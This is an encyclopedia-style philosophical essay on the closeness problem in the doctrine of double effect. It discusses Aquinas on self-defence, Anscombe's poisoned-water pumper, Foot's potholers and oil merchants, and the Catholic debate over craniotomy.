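# The closeness problem in the doctrine of double effect

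## What double effect permits and forbids

The doctrine of double effect is the ethical principle that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even where causing the same harm as an end, or as a means to the good, would be wrong. Catholic theologians developed it from the thirteenth century onwards, mostly by arguing about killing, and philosophers outside the Church have since taken it up, often without the theology. It comes up today in arguments about bombing that kills civilians near a military target and about heavy pain relief for dying patients. In such cases somebody knowingly risks or causes a death and says, often sincerely, that they did not intend it. The closeness problem is the objection that almost anyone can say this about almost any harm, and that no principled rule identifies who is wrong to say it.

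### Aquinas on self-defence

Discussions of double effect usually start with an article in Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae* headed *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense*. Aquinas had to reconcile conflicting authorities. Augustine did not agree that a man may kill to avoid being killed, unless he is a soldier or holds public office, but in Exodus, a householder who kills a thief breaking in is not guilty. Aquinas answers that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends, while the other is "beside the intention". The agent's intention determines the moral kind of the act. A man who fights off an attacker intends to save his own life, and the attacker's death is the other effect, so the act is not unlawful. On this reading, Augustine was condemning only the man who means to kill.

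Aquinas adds two limits. The defender must use no more force than he needs, since an act done with a good intention can still be wrong if it is out of proportion to its end. And a private person may not intend to kill, even to save himself. Soldiers and officers of the law may intend to kill, because they do so for the public good, although they too sin if they act from private hatred.

Scholars disagree about how much of the later doctrine is in this passage. The dispute, which the Jesuit theologian Joseph Mangan reviewed in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949), is about what Aquinas means by "intend". Vicente Alonso argued in 1937 that a person intends only the final goal of an action. On that reading, Aquinas forbids killing for its own sake but would let the defender kill deliberately to survive. Mangan replies that, in the same article, Aquinas says soldiers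 may intend to kill if they do it for the common good. This is killing as a means, Mangan argues, so "intend" must cover means as well as final goals. His argument seems good, though he claims only that his reading is the more reasonable one.

Aquinas's example also concerns an attacker, whereas modern disputes mostly concern people who have attacked nobody. Weiss (2017) argues that Aquinas ruled out foreseeably causing the death of innocent people, whether or not the killer intended it. According to Mangan's history, Cardinal Cajetan, who wrote a commentary on Aquinas in the early sixteenth century, extended the doctrine to innocent victims. Cajetan applied it to a judge who privately knows that the accused is innocent but must follow the court evidence, which points to guilt. He held that the judge may condemn the man because the killing is then accidental to the performance of a lawful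 duty. A modern reader may well wonder how a judge can sentence someone to death without intending the death.

### End, means, side effect

Cajetan also gave a much simpler example, which is enough to define the terms. A doctor gives a sick patient a potion that cures him and also leaves him weak.

The patient's health is the *end*, what the doctor acts for. Giving the potion is the *means*, what the doctor chooses to achieve that end. The weakness is a *side effect* because the doctor expects it but nothing in the plan depends on it. If the patient took the potion and stayed strong, the treatment would have gone better than expected. *Proportionality* concerns whether the cure is worth the weakness. It is reasonable to accept a week in bed to survive a fever. A doctor who accepted lasting frailty to cure a cold would be at fault, even though he intended the frailty no more than the first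 doctor intended the week in bed.

A person intends means as well as ends, and regret does not change this. The philosopher Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, gives the example of people who lock up the dangerously insane to protect everyone else. They may regret the confinement, but they intend it, because it is their means of protecting others. Foot borrows Jeremy Bentham's phrase "oblique intention" for a result that someone foresees without aiming at it.

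Now suppose the doctor had chosen this potion *because* it weakens, to keep a restless patient in bed while a bone set. The weakness would then be a means, but it would hardly be wicked, just as it isn't wicked for a surgeon to amputate a leg to save a life. The doctrine restricts only harms that are wrong, or at least especially hard to justify, to aim at. The standard example is killing an innocent person.

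### The four conditions

Mangan's statement of the doctrine has become a standard one. A person may do something that he foresees will have both a good and a bad effect if four conditions all hold at once.

1. The action, taken in itself, is good or at least neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
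4. There is a reason for allowing the bad effect that is grave enough in proportion to it.

The first condition rules out actions that are wrong regardless of their effects. Jean-Pierre Gury, the nineteenth-century Jesuit whose textbook Mangan treats as the first modern statement of the doctrine, reasons that a person who does something bad in itself is already at fault, and no later good can undo that.

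Mangan takes the second condition to be about the person's ultimate goal. It excludes a doctor who prescribes the potion because the patient is a rival he wants to weaken. The potion may still cure the patient, but curing him is not this doctor's goal.

Most of the argument in later centuries has been about the third condition. Gury bases it on the principle that nobody may do evil, however slight, so that good may come, and he forbids even a lie that would save a man's life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* sets another traditional wording beside Mangan's, which requires the good effect to follow from the action at least as immediately as the bad one. "Immediately" refers to causal order, not time, so a harm that happens first can still be a side effect, provided that the good does not come about through it. Mangan notes that the third condition entails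 the second, since someone who may not intend an evil even as a means certainly may not intend it as a goal.

The fourth condition comes from Aquinas's remark about excessive force. Theologians soon found that it could not be reduced to a formula. The Salmanticenses, who wrote a large seventeenth-century course of theology, held that the reason must be graver when the evil is greater, when it is more certain to follow, when there are fewer ways to prevent it afterwards, and when the cause is nearer to it. Nearness in this sense means that a side effect needs a stronger justification, but the harm is still a side effect. The closeness problem is the worry that a harm might be so near to what the person intends that it is no longer a side effect.

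Many modern accounts also require the person to keep the harm as small as possible and to look for a less harmful way of achieving the same good. Under such a requirement, a doctor choosing between two equally effective drugs must give the less harmful one.

Writers disagree about how to judge proportion. Most compare the size of the harm with the size of the benefit. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, thinks this is usually impossible because goods such as life, knowledge and friendship have no common unit. She instead asks whether accepting the harm would break some other moral rule, most often a rule of fairness. Her example is an air raid, in a just war, on a tiny munitions factory of no particular strategic importance in the middle of a crowded city. The commander does not intend the civilian deaths. But if he would not order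 the raid were the factory beside a camp holding his own captured soldiers, he is treating the people of the city unfairly, and the raid is wrong. Comparing harm with benefit would also forbid this raid, so the example does not settle which approach is right, though it does show that proportionality can be judged without measuring one against the other.

### Unintended harm that is still murder

The doctrine does not excuse every harm that the agent did not intend, though it is commonly misunderstood to do so. Foot shows this with two cases. In the first, which she says really happened, merchants sold cooking oil they knew to be poisonous and killed a number of people. In the second, which she imagines, unemployed gravediggers desperate for business get hold of the same oil and sell it or give it away to create orders for graves.

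The gravediggers need people to die, whereas the merchants could say that nobody's death was part of their plan, since they would have kept the same money if every customer had survived. Yet both are murderers in morality and in law, and Foot points out that a believer in double effect need not find the slightest difference in wickedness between them. The gravediggers fail the third of the four conditions because the deaths are their means of getting trade. The merchants pass the third but fail the fourth, because earning a living is not nearly a grave enough reason for poisoning people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar medical case: a doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if he sincerely intends only to stop the pain.

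The doctrine claims only that, in some cases, the good at stake is important enough to justify a harm as a side effect but not to justify the same harm as a means. If the good is trivial, as with the merchants, whether the harm is a means or a side effect makes no difference to permissibility.

Double effect classifies harms by their place in the agent's plan, not by whether the agent does or allows them. Harms of either kind can be intended or unintended. A person who wants someone dead may deliberately let him die, while the merchants kill their customers without aiming at any death.

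### Absolute and weaker versions

The Catholic tradition absolutely forbids intentionally killing the innocent, even in an emergency. Proportionality cannot justify such a killing, because it applies only to side effects. Moschella defends a version of this ban that covers intentional damage to any basic human good, including life and health. Her version is also stricter than Aquinas's view on soldiers. She cites the Catholic philosopher Germain Grisez, who held that a consistent follower of Aquinas would allow even soldiers to kill only if they do not strictly intend to.

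Moschella gives several reasons why an absolute rule should apply to intending harm rather than to causing it, and the most persuasive is perhaps the practical one. People can always refrain from aiming at a harm, but they cannot avoid every unintended harm, because any choice neglects something. Someone who spends an evening finishing a paper, for example, is not spending it with friends, who may feel snubbed. An absolute rule against causing damage to any basic good would therefore be impossible to obey. Even a ban confined to causing death would condemn the self-defender in Aquinas's example and any surgeon whose patient died in a risky operation that was the patient's only chance. If the ban covers only intended death, it can be absolute and still leave these people free to act.

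The weaker version does not rule out all intended harm. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, states it as a "stronger presumption" against an action that harms the innocent as an intended effect than against a comparable action that causes the same amount of harm as a foreseen effect. The absolute version forbids killing one innocent person even if that were the only way to save a whole city. The weaker version requires a far better justification for that killing than for a death caused as a side effect, and leaves open whether saving a city is good enough.

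Moschella thinks little of weak versions, and agrees with two critics of the doctrine that one of them, which says only that it is worse to break a moral norm intentionally than foreseeably, is trivial. McMahan's version does not seem trivial, because some philosophers would have to reject it. T. M. Scanlon and others hold that an intention can show a fault in the agent's reasoning but does not by itself make an otherwise permissible act wrong.

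A mistake about intention matters more under the absolute version than under the weaker one. The absolute version forbids an act if the agent intends an innocent person's death, but if the death is a side effect, it must be weighed against the good the act achieves. Under the weaker version, misclassifying the death gives it too much or too little weight, but a large enough good might outweigh it either way. Both versions need a way to tell which harms a person intends.

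### How a narrow intention lets the harm out

On Moschella's strict account of intention, a person intends his end and whatever he takes to be necessary, in his plan, for reaching it. Everything else is a side effect, even if it is certain to happen and causally inseparable from what he intends. This gives the result Aquinas needed for self-defense. If the defender's blow only stuned the attacker and did no lasting damage, the defender would have everything he wanted, so the attacker's death is not part of his plan even when the blow kills.

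But other people can use the same test. Foot presents her gravediggers as a clear case of intended killing, yet their plan strictly needs only orders for graves. It would work just as well if the victims fell into a deep coma and their families, taking them for dead, ordered the graves. So a gravedigger could say that he intended the orders and merely foresaw the deaths. Nobody would accept this, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it if intention is as narrow as the self-defence case requires. A pilot who bombs civilians to frighten their government into surrender could similarly say that he needs them only to seem dead.

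The problem is general, because the third condition forbids a harm only if the agent intends it, and a narrow enough statement of what he intends will leave the harm out. *Plans and their Accomplishment* says that for many actions that seem wrong because they use an evil as a means, we can fully explain the action by supposing that the agent intended something close to the evil instead. McMahan observes that a plan very rarely requires, in the strictest sense, a person's death. He warns that if agents intend only what their plans strictly require, the traditional doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive".

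The natural repair is to count a harm as intended when it is close enough to something the agent plainly intends. Foot asked in 1967 what the criterion of closeness should be, but set the question aside. Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, argues that critics have exaggerated the difficulty and that the doctrine can do without such a criterion. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* distinguishes several objections that share the name and argues that the strongest may be a dilemma that remains unsolved. If a criterion is wanted, it has to count the harm as intended in the gravediggers' case but not in the case of Aquinas's defender, even though the blow that stops the attacker may also kill him.

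## The man who pumps poisoned water: one action, many descriptions

A gravedigger who says that he intended only the orders for graves gives a true description of what he did, but leaves out the deaths. By handing out the oil, he both drummed up trade and killed people. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) examined how one action can have many true descriptions, and argued that a person may act intentionally under some of them and not under others.

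She was a Catholic philosopher at Oxford, and in 1956 she publicly opposed the university's plan to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. She said that Truman had killed innocent people as a means of making Japan surrender, and that this was murder. By her account, a college official replied that nobody should blame Truman merely because "his signature is at the foot of the order". Wiseman, in *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Intention*, argues that the book grew out of quarrels like this one. Anyone who thinks that some kinds of action are always forbidden needs a way to tell which kind a person has done, because Truman's act could be described as murder or as signing a piece of paper, which nobody forbids.

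### The question "Why?"

Anscombe's main example, which God and the Good Life's *Anscombe’s Intention* reprints for students, is a man pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison. The people in the house control a great state and are exterminating the Jews, and the poisoner has worked out that better men will take over if they die. He has told the man at the pump all of this. As the man pumps, his arm goes up and down, its shadow on a rockery looks like a face from one spot, and the pump clicks in a noticeable rhythm.

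We can find out which of these things he is doing intentionally by asking him "Why are you doing that?", meaning his reason for acting rather than a cause or evidence. If he has joined the plot, he is moving his arm to work the pump, working the pump to fill the cistern, and filling the cistern to poison the household. But if someone asks why he is beating out that rhythm, he may say that he didn't know he was. The question then has no application, as Anscombe puts it, and he is not beating out the rhythm intentionally. It also has no application to a movement he can't help, such as a muscular spasm. The question does apply if he answers "No particular reason", because a person can drum his fingers intentionally and for no reason.

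The four descriptions that pass the test form a series, which she letters A to D. Each one after the first gives the intention with which he does what the previous one describes. Poisoning the household is his intention in filling the cistern and also in moving his arm. The series sets out how his reasons depend on one another, so he need not have gone through it in his head when he acted. It also matches the traditional division of an action into means and end, and it does not include the shadow or the clicking.

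The test has weaknesses as a definition of intentional action. Speaks (2009), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, gives the example of someone trying to make ten carbon copies at once, who can't tell whether he is succeeding until he checks. If all ten come out, he made them intentionally, though he didn't know it at the time. This matters little for double effect, which concerns harms that the agent expects. Self-deception is a more awkward problem, because a man who deceives himself about his reasons could answer "Why?" sincerely but wrongly, and we would then misjudge whether he intended the harm.

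### Only doing his job

Now suppose that the man has no part in the plot but knows that the water is poisoned. When asked why he is poisoning the household, he says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his usual job. He can't claim ignorance, but his answer gives no reason for poisoning anyone. Anscombe therefore accepts that he fills the cistern intentionally but does not intentionally poison the people who drink from it.

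This does not acquit him. Anscombe held that choosing to kill the innocent as a means is always murder, while doing something else that one knows will kill them may or may not be, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*. In her pamphlet against Truman's degree, she treats foreseen killing as murder if the killer is unscrupulous about the likely deaths. So the indifferent pumper is in much the same position as Foot's oil merchants, who could also say that nobody's death was part of their plan.

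A guilty plotter could give the same answer. Anscombe replies that the answer has to be true, and that the man cannot make it true by saying it, aloud or to himself. Pumping must really be his usual job, and he must not do anything else that makes sense only as help with the poisoning, such as calling away a member of the household who is about to notice something odd at the well. She then imagines that the poisoner hires him. He may care only about the money, but he earns it by pumping poisoned water. He can't claim that he intended merely to pump water, because nobody can disown what he does as a means to his own end.

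That argument establishes that the hired man intends to pump *poisoned* water. It is less clear that the argument shows he intends the deaths, since he might collect his wages even if the household had gone away for the month. The closeness problem therefore arises again, this time over whether pumping poisoned water is too close to killing the household for him to intend one without the other.

As Speaks reconstructs Anscombe's reply, no conscious episode could fix what a person intends, because we can always imagine the episode without the intention. A man might say to himself "I hereby intend to be honest" as a joke. In a later paper, which Chappell quotes at length in *What have I done?* (2013), Anscombe accused users of double effect of an "absurd device". They choose a harmless description of an action and declare that it is the intentional one. In the same way, someone could claim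 to be merely moving a knife through a region of space that happens to contain a human neck. She says that the circumstances and the immediate facts about the chosen means determine which descriptions a person must admit.

This is surely right about the knife, but it leaves a puzzle about the pump. The indifferent man may also know exactly what will happen, yet he does not have to admit that he is poisoning people intentionally. She explains the knife case by saying that doing the one thing is doing the other, and "so closely" that nobody can pretend to intend only the first. She does not say how close the two must be. Stuchlik, who defends an account of intentional action like hers, notes that philosophers often think the closeness problem is especially serious for such accounts.

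### Stretching and squeezing

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg named a related feature of how we talk about actions the "accordion effect". We can usually stretch the description of an action to include its results, or squeeze it to leave them out. "He moved his arm", "he filled the cistern" and "he killed the people in the house" may all describe the same action. Truman's defender squeezed the description of Truman's action down to signing his name.

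Donald Davidson took up Feinberg's idea in his essay "Agency" (1971), where he tried to say what makes a person the agent of something and not merely a cause of it. He imagines an officer who presses a button, thinking it will summon a steward with a cup of tea. Instead, it fires a torpedo, which sinks a ship. The officer sank the ship, though he didn't know he was doing so. If a wave had thrown him against the button, his fall would have caused the sinking, but he would not have been its agent. For Davidson, then, we can stretch an action to cover its results only if the person was doing something intentionally, even if only ringing for tea. If they were, we can stretch the action to cover unwelcome and unsuspected results as easily as intended ones.

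The length of a description is a poor guide to intention. If the pumper was in the plot, the deaths were part of his plan even if he says "I only moved my arm." His accuser can truly say "you killed them" without having shown that he meant to.

### One action or several

Philosophers have also disagreed about how many actions the man at the pump performs. One view is that he performs a single action, which all four descriptions pick out. Alvin Goldman, who rejected this view in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), attributed it to both Davidson and Anscombe. It is commonly stated as the thesis that if a person does one thing by doing another, the two are the same action. Wiseman thinks it is a mistake to read Anscombe as proposing a theory here. Anscombe said that her remark about one action having many descriptions "isn't a philosophical thesis at all", and she always balked at the question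 of what it is that has these descriptions.

Goldman thought that moving an arm, filling a cistern and poisoning a household are different acts, because each consists in the person's having a different property. One of his reasons was that the man poisons the household by pumping but does not pump by poisoning the household, which is hard to explain if the pumping and the poisoning are the same act.

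Anscombe herself also raises a problem about time. The man stops pumping at noon, and the people die months later. If his pumping was his killing them, he had apparently killed them while they were still alive. The usual reply is that a new description can become true of an action after it is finished. In the same way, a house becomes a president's birthplace only when someone born there wins an election, though the house hasn't changed. This seems a fair answer, but it still sounds odd to say, before anyone has died, that the killing is over.

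Neither side's count of actions shows which results the man intends. If there is only one action, his pumping is both his poisoning the household and his clicking out a rhythm, so if that identity made the poisoning intentional, it would make the clicking intentional too. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, who with a single blow strikes a man intentionally and his father unintentionally. If there are several acts, we can list the poisoning and the clicking separately from the pumping, but we still have to ask which acts on the list are intentional. Goldman answers this by looking to the agent's plan, and Davidson by looking to the agent's reasons. Both need a test beyond the count of actions, and the gravedigger's defence is an attempt to exploit whichever test is used.

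### What others can see

Chappell thinks that intentions are normally public, and that philosophers have looked for the test of intention in the wrong place. When a man walks into a bar, licking his lips and feeling for his wallet, we can see that he intends to get a drink. He may tell himself that he is only there to ask after a friend, but if he has said so every evening for twenty-five years and has always stayed until closing time, the regulars know his intention better than he does. This view can therefore account for self-deception, which was a problem for the question "Why?".

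Chappell argues that intentions are fixed by convention, the shared understanding of what counts as doing a given thing. Someone who knows about guns cannot fire one at a person's head and decide privately that he is not trying to kill, just as an English speaker cannot utter an ordinary English sentence and decide privately that it means something else. Conventions differ between societies (Chappell has heard that a belch after dinner is an insult in Reigate and a compliment in Riyadh), but within a society, what someone has done is an objective matter.

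Chappell does not count every expected result as intended. Someone who goes for a bicycle ride knows for certain that it will slightly alter the regional health statistics, but does not intend that result. The same rider may intend to beat a personal best while thinking it unlikely. Chappell also does not think that closeness can determine which results are intended. People who bury a time capsule intend to dig a hole and to tell the people of 2350 about their lives. They may know that they are also providing loot for twenty-second-century thieves, but they do not intend to, even though that result comes between the two intended ones in time.

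The rival view is that an intention depends on the agent's plan. An example in Roughley's *The Double Failure of ‘Double Effect’* supports this view. A pilot bombs a munitions depot to shorten the war, accepting that children in a nearby school will die. The enemy surrenders, but only because of the children's deaths. If a means were whatever actually brought about the good result, the raid would be wrong because it had worked, and might have been permissible if it had achieved nothing. That is absurd, so what counts must be how the pilot expected the raid to work. The pump case also supports this view. One man may keep pumping because it is his job, and another in the same job because he is delighted to be killing the household, yet a bystander might see no difference between them. Chappell would reply that other evidence often separates such people, as it does in court, but evidence of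 an intention is not what the intention consists in. Speaks makes a similar objection to Anscombe, comparing intentions to electrons, which we learn about from blips on a measuring device but which do not depend on the blips.

Much of Chappell's attack is on the idea that our intentions are whatever we tell ourselves they are. A plan theorist can reject that idea too. Pascal mocked a Jesuit argument that a gentleman may answer a challenge to a duel if he intends only to walk in a field and defend himself if attacked. This man misreports his plan, which plainly includes the duel, because he went to that field at that hour to save his honour by meeting his challenger. A plan theorist has a harder time with an agent who reports his plan correctly, as the gravedigger may do when he says that comas would have suited him as well as deaths.

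Public convention gives a clear answer about the gravedigger, since anyone would say that he set out to poison people. It is less helpful with Aquinas's case of killing in self-defence. Chappell holds that a woman who shoots a rapist in the head intends to kill him and is entirely justified in doing so. Germain Grisez denied that his death was her chosen means. Chappell's description is much more natural, but Aquinas had said that a private person may not intend to kill even in self-defence, so accepting that description means giving up the explanation that double effect was supposed to provide. Chappell accepts some drawbacks of this kind and would reword the ban on murder so that it forbids intending to kill an innocent person only "where it is open to you not to".

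Chappell still relies partly on plans. In one standard trolley case, an agent can save five people by turning a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, but only if it hits a man standing there and stops. Chappell argues that the agent intends to hit him, because she would think her plan had failed if the trolley missed. This is a plan theorist's test, and it shows only that the agent needs the trolley to hit the man. To get from the hit to the death, Chappell adds that, as people usually tell the story, hitting him means killing him. That step depends on shared understanding, but Grisez would not have accepted it, even though he spoke the same language and knew that a bullet in the head kills.

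## Crushing a skull and blasting a trapped man

Grisez took the same view of *craniotomy*, an operation that Catholic moralists had debated since the nineteenth century. When a baby's head was too large to pass through the birth canal, doctors once crushed the skull, sometimes after emptying it, so that they could pull the body out. If they did nothing, mother and child would usually both die.

Moralists compared the craniotomy with a hysterectomy on a pregnant woman who has cancer of the womb. The surgeon removes the womb with the child inside it, and the child is too young to survive outside. Virtually all Catholic moralists allow this operation. It cures the woman by removing the cancer, and it would cure her just as well if she were not pregnant, so the child's death is a side effect. In the craniotomy, the doctor saves the mother through what he does to the child's body, and most moralists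 took him to be killing the child as a means of saving her.

Many non-Catholics considered this sophistry. Foot asks why the method should matter if a doctor may bring about the child's death. The permitted hysterectomy may even shorten the child's life by weeks, whereas a child whose skull the doctor crushes was about to die anyway.

### The Holy Office

In 1884, the Archbishop of Lyons asked the Holy Office, the Vatican department responsible for doctrine, whether Catholic schools could safely teach that craniotomy is permissible when mother and child would otherwise both die. *Denzinger EN 3146*, an English text from the standard collection of Church documents, gives the reply as "It cannot be safely taught." In 1889, the Archbishop of Cambrai received a similar answer, which also covered "every surgical operation that directly kills the fetus or the pregnant mother".

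A third question, in 1895, concerned a doctor given the name Titius. He had concluded that pregnancy itself was killing his patient, so he induced delivery. He used methods meant to deliver the fetus alive, although it was too immature to live for long. The Holy Office told him that he could not safely do this again, and cited its two earlier replies. In 1898, it allowed doctors to hasten a birth for good reasons if they took proper care of both lives, and it allowed Caesarean sections.

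Titius did not crush the child's skull, and he would presumably have been glad if the child had lived. On a narrow account of intention, the child's death was clearly a side effect, yet the Holy Office treated his case as covered by its replies on craniotomy. It seems to have meant more by "direct" killing than killing as an end or a means, unless it had another reason that it did not give. It was also wary of narrow intentions in a case about divorce. In 1886, some French bishops asked whether a judge could grant a divorce to a couple validly married in the eyes of the Church if he intended to break only the civil contract, and the Holy Office said no.

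### One event, or two that are too close

H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher, argued in 1967 that Catholic moralists had misapplied their own distinction to craniotomy. According to Foot, Hart held that the child's death is not strictly a means to saving the mother, so anyone who separates direct from oblique intention should class it as an unwanted but foreseen consequence. To save the mother, the doctor only needs to make the child's head smaller. If the child survived with a crushed skull, the doctor could still deliver it and save her.

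Foot grants that this is a reasonable way to read the doctrine's language, but thinks it would make nonsense of the doctrine. She gives two replies. The first is that crushing the skull and killing the child are a single event. We may want an event under one description and not under another, but we cannot split it into two events and claim to aim at only one. The second is that even if they are two events, they are "much too close" for the doctrine to apply.

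Foot's single-event reply does little to answer Hart. On Anscombe's account, the man at the pump performs one action, which is intentional under some descriptions and not under others. So even if the crushing and the killing are one event, the surgeon might intend it as a crushing and not as a killing. Foot says that an event can be wanted under one description and unwanted under another, which is nearly all Hart needs. It is also doubtful that there is only one event. Finnis, Grisez and Boyle (2001), in *"Direct" and "Indirect"*, describe a possible version of the operation in which the surgeon cuts and squeezes the skull without emptying it, hoping the child will live. Foot's case against Hart therefore rests mostly on closeness.

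She supports it with a story already well known to philosophers. A party of potholers lets a fat man lead the way out of a cave, and he gets stuck in the entrance, trapping the others behind him as floodwater rises. They will drown unless they blast him out with a stick of dynamite they have with them. In one version, the man's head is inside the cave and he will drown with them. In the other, rescuers will eventually free him.

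The potholers might say that they didn't want to kill the trapped man, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot believes that people who use double effect would rightly reject this, though she admits they would have considerable difficulty explaining where to draw the line. If anything very close to what we literally aim at counts as part of our aim, she asks, what is the criterion of closeness? She doesn't answer this and turns to cases that are clear on any reasonable definition. Later philosophers have proposed many criteria.

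Foot also gives the potholers a less absurd excuse, that they wanted "only to blast him out of the cave". We can just about imagine a man surviving that. But nobody can be in small pieces and alive, so a person who aims at the pieces is aiming at something that includes the death. The crushed skull seems to fall between these two cases, since it would almost always kill a baby but is not the same thing as the baby's death.

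Foot thinks the potholers may sometimes blast the trapped man rather than drown. She compares the case where he will drown anyway with that of a child who will die whatever anyone does, and thinks it reasonable to save the person who can be saved, whatever the method. An absolute ban on intentional killing applies even here, which she counts as a great objection to it. The worst dilemma she considers is a labour in which the mother will die without a craniotomy, but doctors could deliver the child safely after her death. Foot thinks the doctrine may be right to forbid the operation in this case, though for the wrong reason. She notes that, in general, we do not think we may kill one innocent person to rescue another.

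If she is right, a criterion of closeness alone could not explain our reactions to the cave. The potholers have the same plan in both versions, so the man's death is equally close to it in both. The versions differ in how much he has to lose.

### Changing the size of the head

Finnis, Grisez and Boyle accept that the surgeon who crushes the skull need not intend the death, though Foot thought the same claim ridiculous when made about the potholers. They argue that we must look at an act from the point of view of the person deliberating about it. That person considers *proposals*, which are plans to do something for some benefit, and chooses one. As on Moschella's strict account, he intends only the ends and means in the plan he chooses.

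They illustrate this with a woman who has an uncontrollable stutter and decides to give evidence at her brother's trial. She knows she will stutter, and the stutter is part of her speech, not a later result of it. But she does not choose to stutter, and does her best not to. In another example, a farmer castrates calves to make them fat and manageable. He would leave some fertile for breeding if that were more profitable. He does not intend to make them sterile, although an observer could not tell his action from that of a farmer who did.

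They also reject the traditional wording, which requires the good effect to follow at least as immediately as the bad one. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade uses his body as a shield. Its destruction absorbs the blast and saves his comrades, but he does not choose that destruction as a means. They think the old textbook writers were wrong to look for causes, which an outsider can observe, instead of what the person chose.

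They say that a surgeon performing a craniotomy can propose simply "to alter the child's physical dimensions and remove him or her". The child's death does nothing to help achieve this, and the surgeon would do the same if the child were already dead. They argue that nobody would perform an elective late abortion on a dead child, because its purpose is to kill. They treat this difference as a sign of what each doctor intends, not as a definition of intention.

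They claim only that the surgeon can propose this. If he had decided to kill the child so that it would be easier to remove, he would intend its death, even if his hands made the same movements. They give the example of a spy who pushes his house guest off a cliff because she has discovered his treason. He loathes doing it, and he checks that she is dead. He might protest that he needed only her silence, but he chose to get it by killing her. The view therefore doesn't excuse people merely because a less lethal plan would have served their purpose. But it makes the truth about an act depend on deliberation that nobody else can observe.

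Causing a death can be wrong even when the death is unintended, as with Foot's oil merchants. Finnis and colleagues judge side effects largely by whether it is fair to impose them. If a woman has a slow-growing cancer of the womb and the surgeon could save her child by waiting a few weeks without much greater risk to her, it is gravely unjust to operate at once, even though he does not intend the child's death. On their account, someone who bombs an aircraft to collect the insurance on it does not intend to kill the passengers either, but still does a grave wrong. In the craniotomy, the surgeon must be fair to both mother and baby. Finnis and colleagues do not decide whether the operation is fair, but they observe that the child is expected to die whatever anyone does.

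The three are loyal Catholics, so they also have to explain the Holy Office's replies. They read "cannot be safely taught" as guidance on how teachers and doctors should act while a question remains doubtful, not as a claim that the practice is wrong. This reading is fair enough for the 1884 reply but seems more strained for the 1889 one, in which the Holy Office put craniotomy alongside every operation that "directly kills". The three accept that the replies effectively ended the debate among theologians of the time, and that Catholic doctors who received them should have assumed that craniotomy was wrong.

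### Replies to the strict view

Anscombe's complaint about people who choose their intentions to suit themselves does not count against Finnis and colleagues, because they hold that a proposal is a fact about how someone deliberated, and that he may misreport this fact even to himself. She also made the complaint in an essay on war, which First Things' *The Use and Abuse of Double Effect* quotes.

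The argument about the knife and the neck in her 1982 address is a more serious threat to them, because it applies to honest people too. If the circumstances and the immediate facts about the chosen means determine which descriptions a person must admit, a surgeon can hardly say that he is only making an object smaller when the object is a living child's head. The cases are not quite parallel, because the man with the knife leaves the neck out of his description, whereas the surgeon admits that he is crushing a child's skull and leaves out only the death. To show that he intends the death, we would have to show that it is one of the immediate facts about the crushing and not a result of it, which raises the closeness problem again.

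The Jesuit philosopher Kevin Flannery tried to show that hysterectomy and craniotomy differ in their logic. First, surgeons perform a hysterectomy on the woman but a craniotomy on the child. Second, he says, we can leave the killing out of our description of a craniotomy only by artificially calling it a "cranium-narrowing operation", whereas the word "hysterectomy" already leaves out the child's death. Finnis and colleagues answer the first point that a man defending himself also acts on the person he kills, yet Aquinas thought he need not intend the death. This is a good reply to anyone who accepts Aquinas on self-defence. The second point seems weak in any case, since "craniotomy" strictly means only cutting the skull.

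Stephen Brock, another Catholic philosopher, objects to the operation even supposing that the surgeon does not aim at death. He argues that the surgeon still aims to crush an innocent person's skull, which is an injustice in itself. He measures how great an injustice it is by the worth of an intact skull, on which the person's life depends. Warren Quinn also looked for a fault in such operations that did not require an intention to kill.

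Finnis and colleagues reply that "cranium-narrowing" describes the chosen act better than "producing a crushed skull". This is not very convincing, because Grisez himself described craniotomy as emptying and crushing the child's head so that it can come out. Their better reply is that it is far from clear that this child's life depends on an intact skull, since the child will die even with one. But that answers only the charge that the operation is unfair, and a critic could still say that the surgeon intends a terrible injury.

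Jean Porter, a theologian at Notre Dame, questioned the whole method in *"Direct" and "Indirect" in Grisez's Moral Theory* (1996). She argued that everyone who acts is seeking some good, so if people may describe their intentions by that good and treat the harm as a side effect, it is difficult to see how double effect could rule anything out. She suspected that Grisez reached his moral verdicts first and then used the distinction to justify them.

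In reply, Finnis and colleagues say that an honest description has to include the means a person chose as well as the good he hoped for. They imagine a shopkeeper who announces, as a bluff, that she will kill the next robber. She then sees a young man reach into his coat, aims at his shoulder and hits his heart. A jury might well convict her of intentional killing, but it would be mistaken. The example supports their claim that there is a truth about what she intended, though it will hardly reassure anyone who worries that other people could not discover it. They are more persuasive against the charge that Grisez merely rationalises verdicts he already holds, because his view of craniotomy goes against the tradition that, according to Porter, he set out to justify.

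Finnis had once made a similar criticism. As O'Brien and Koons recount in *Objects of Intention*, Grisez's early test of intention was to imagine that surgeons could put a dismembered fetus back together and bring it to term in an artificial womb. If the mother and the surgeon would take that chance, they need not be intending its death now. In 1973, Finnis objected that a suicide could use the same reasoning and say that he was choosing "only a long space of peace and quiet", after which he would gladly be revived. Finnis later abandoned the objection. O'Brien and Koons think he was right the first time, because the new account in terms of proposals indirectly reintroduces the old imaginary cases.

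The view can also extend to abortion. Judith Jarvis Thomson had defended abortion partly by distinguishing a woman's right to remove a fetus from her body from a right to kill it. In 1977, Boyle agreed that the abortions she had in mind were indirect killings, but he still thought them wrong. Because the absolute ban on intentional killing no longer covered them, he had to object on grounds of proportionality, the part of the doctrine that leaves the most room for disagreement.

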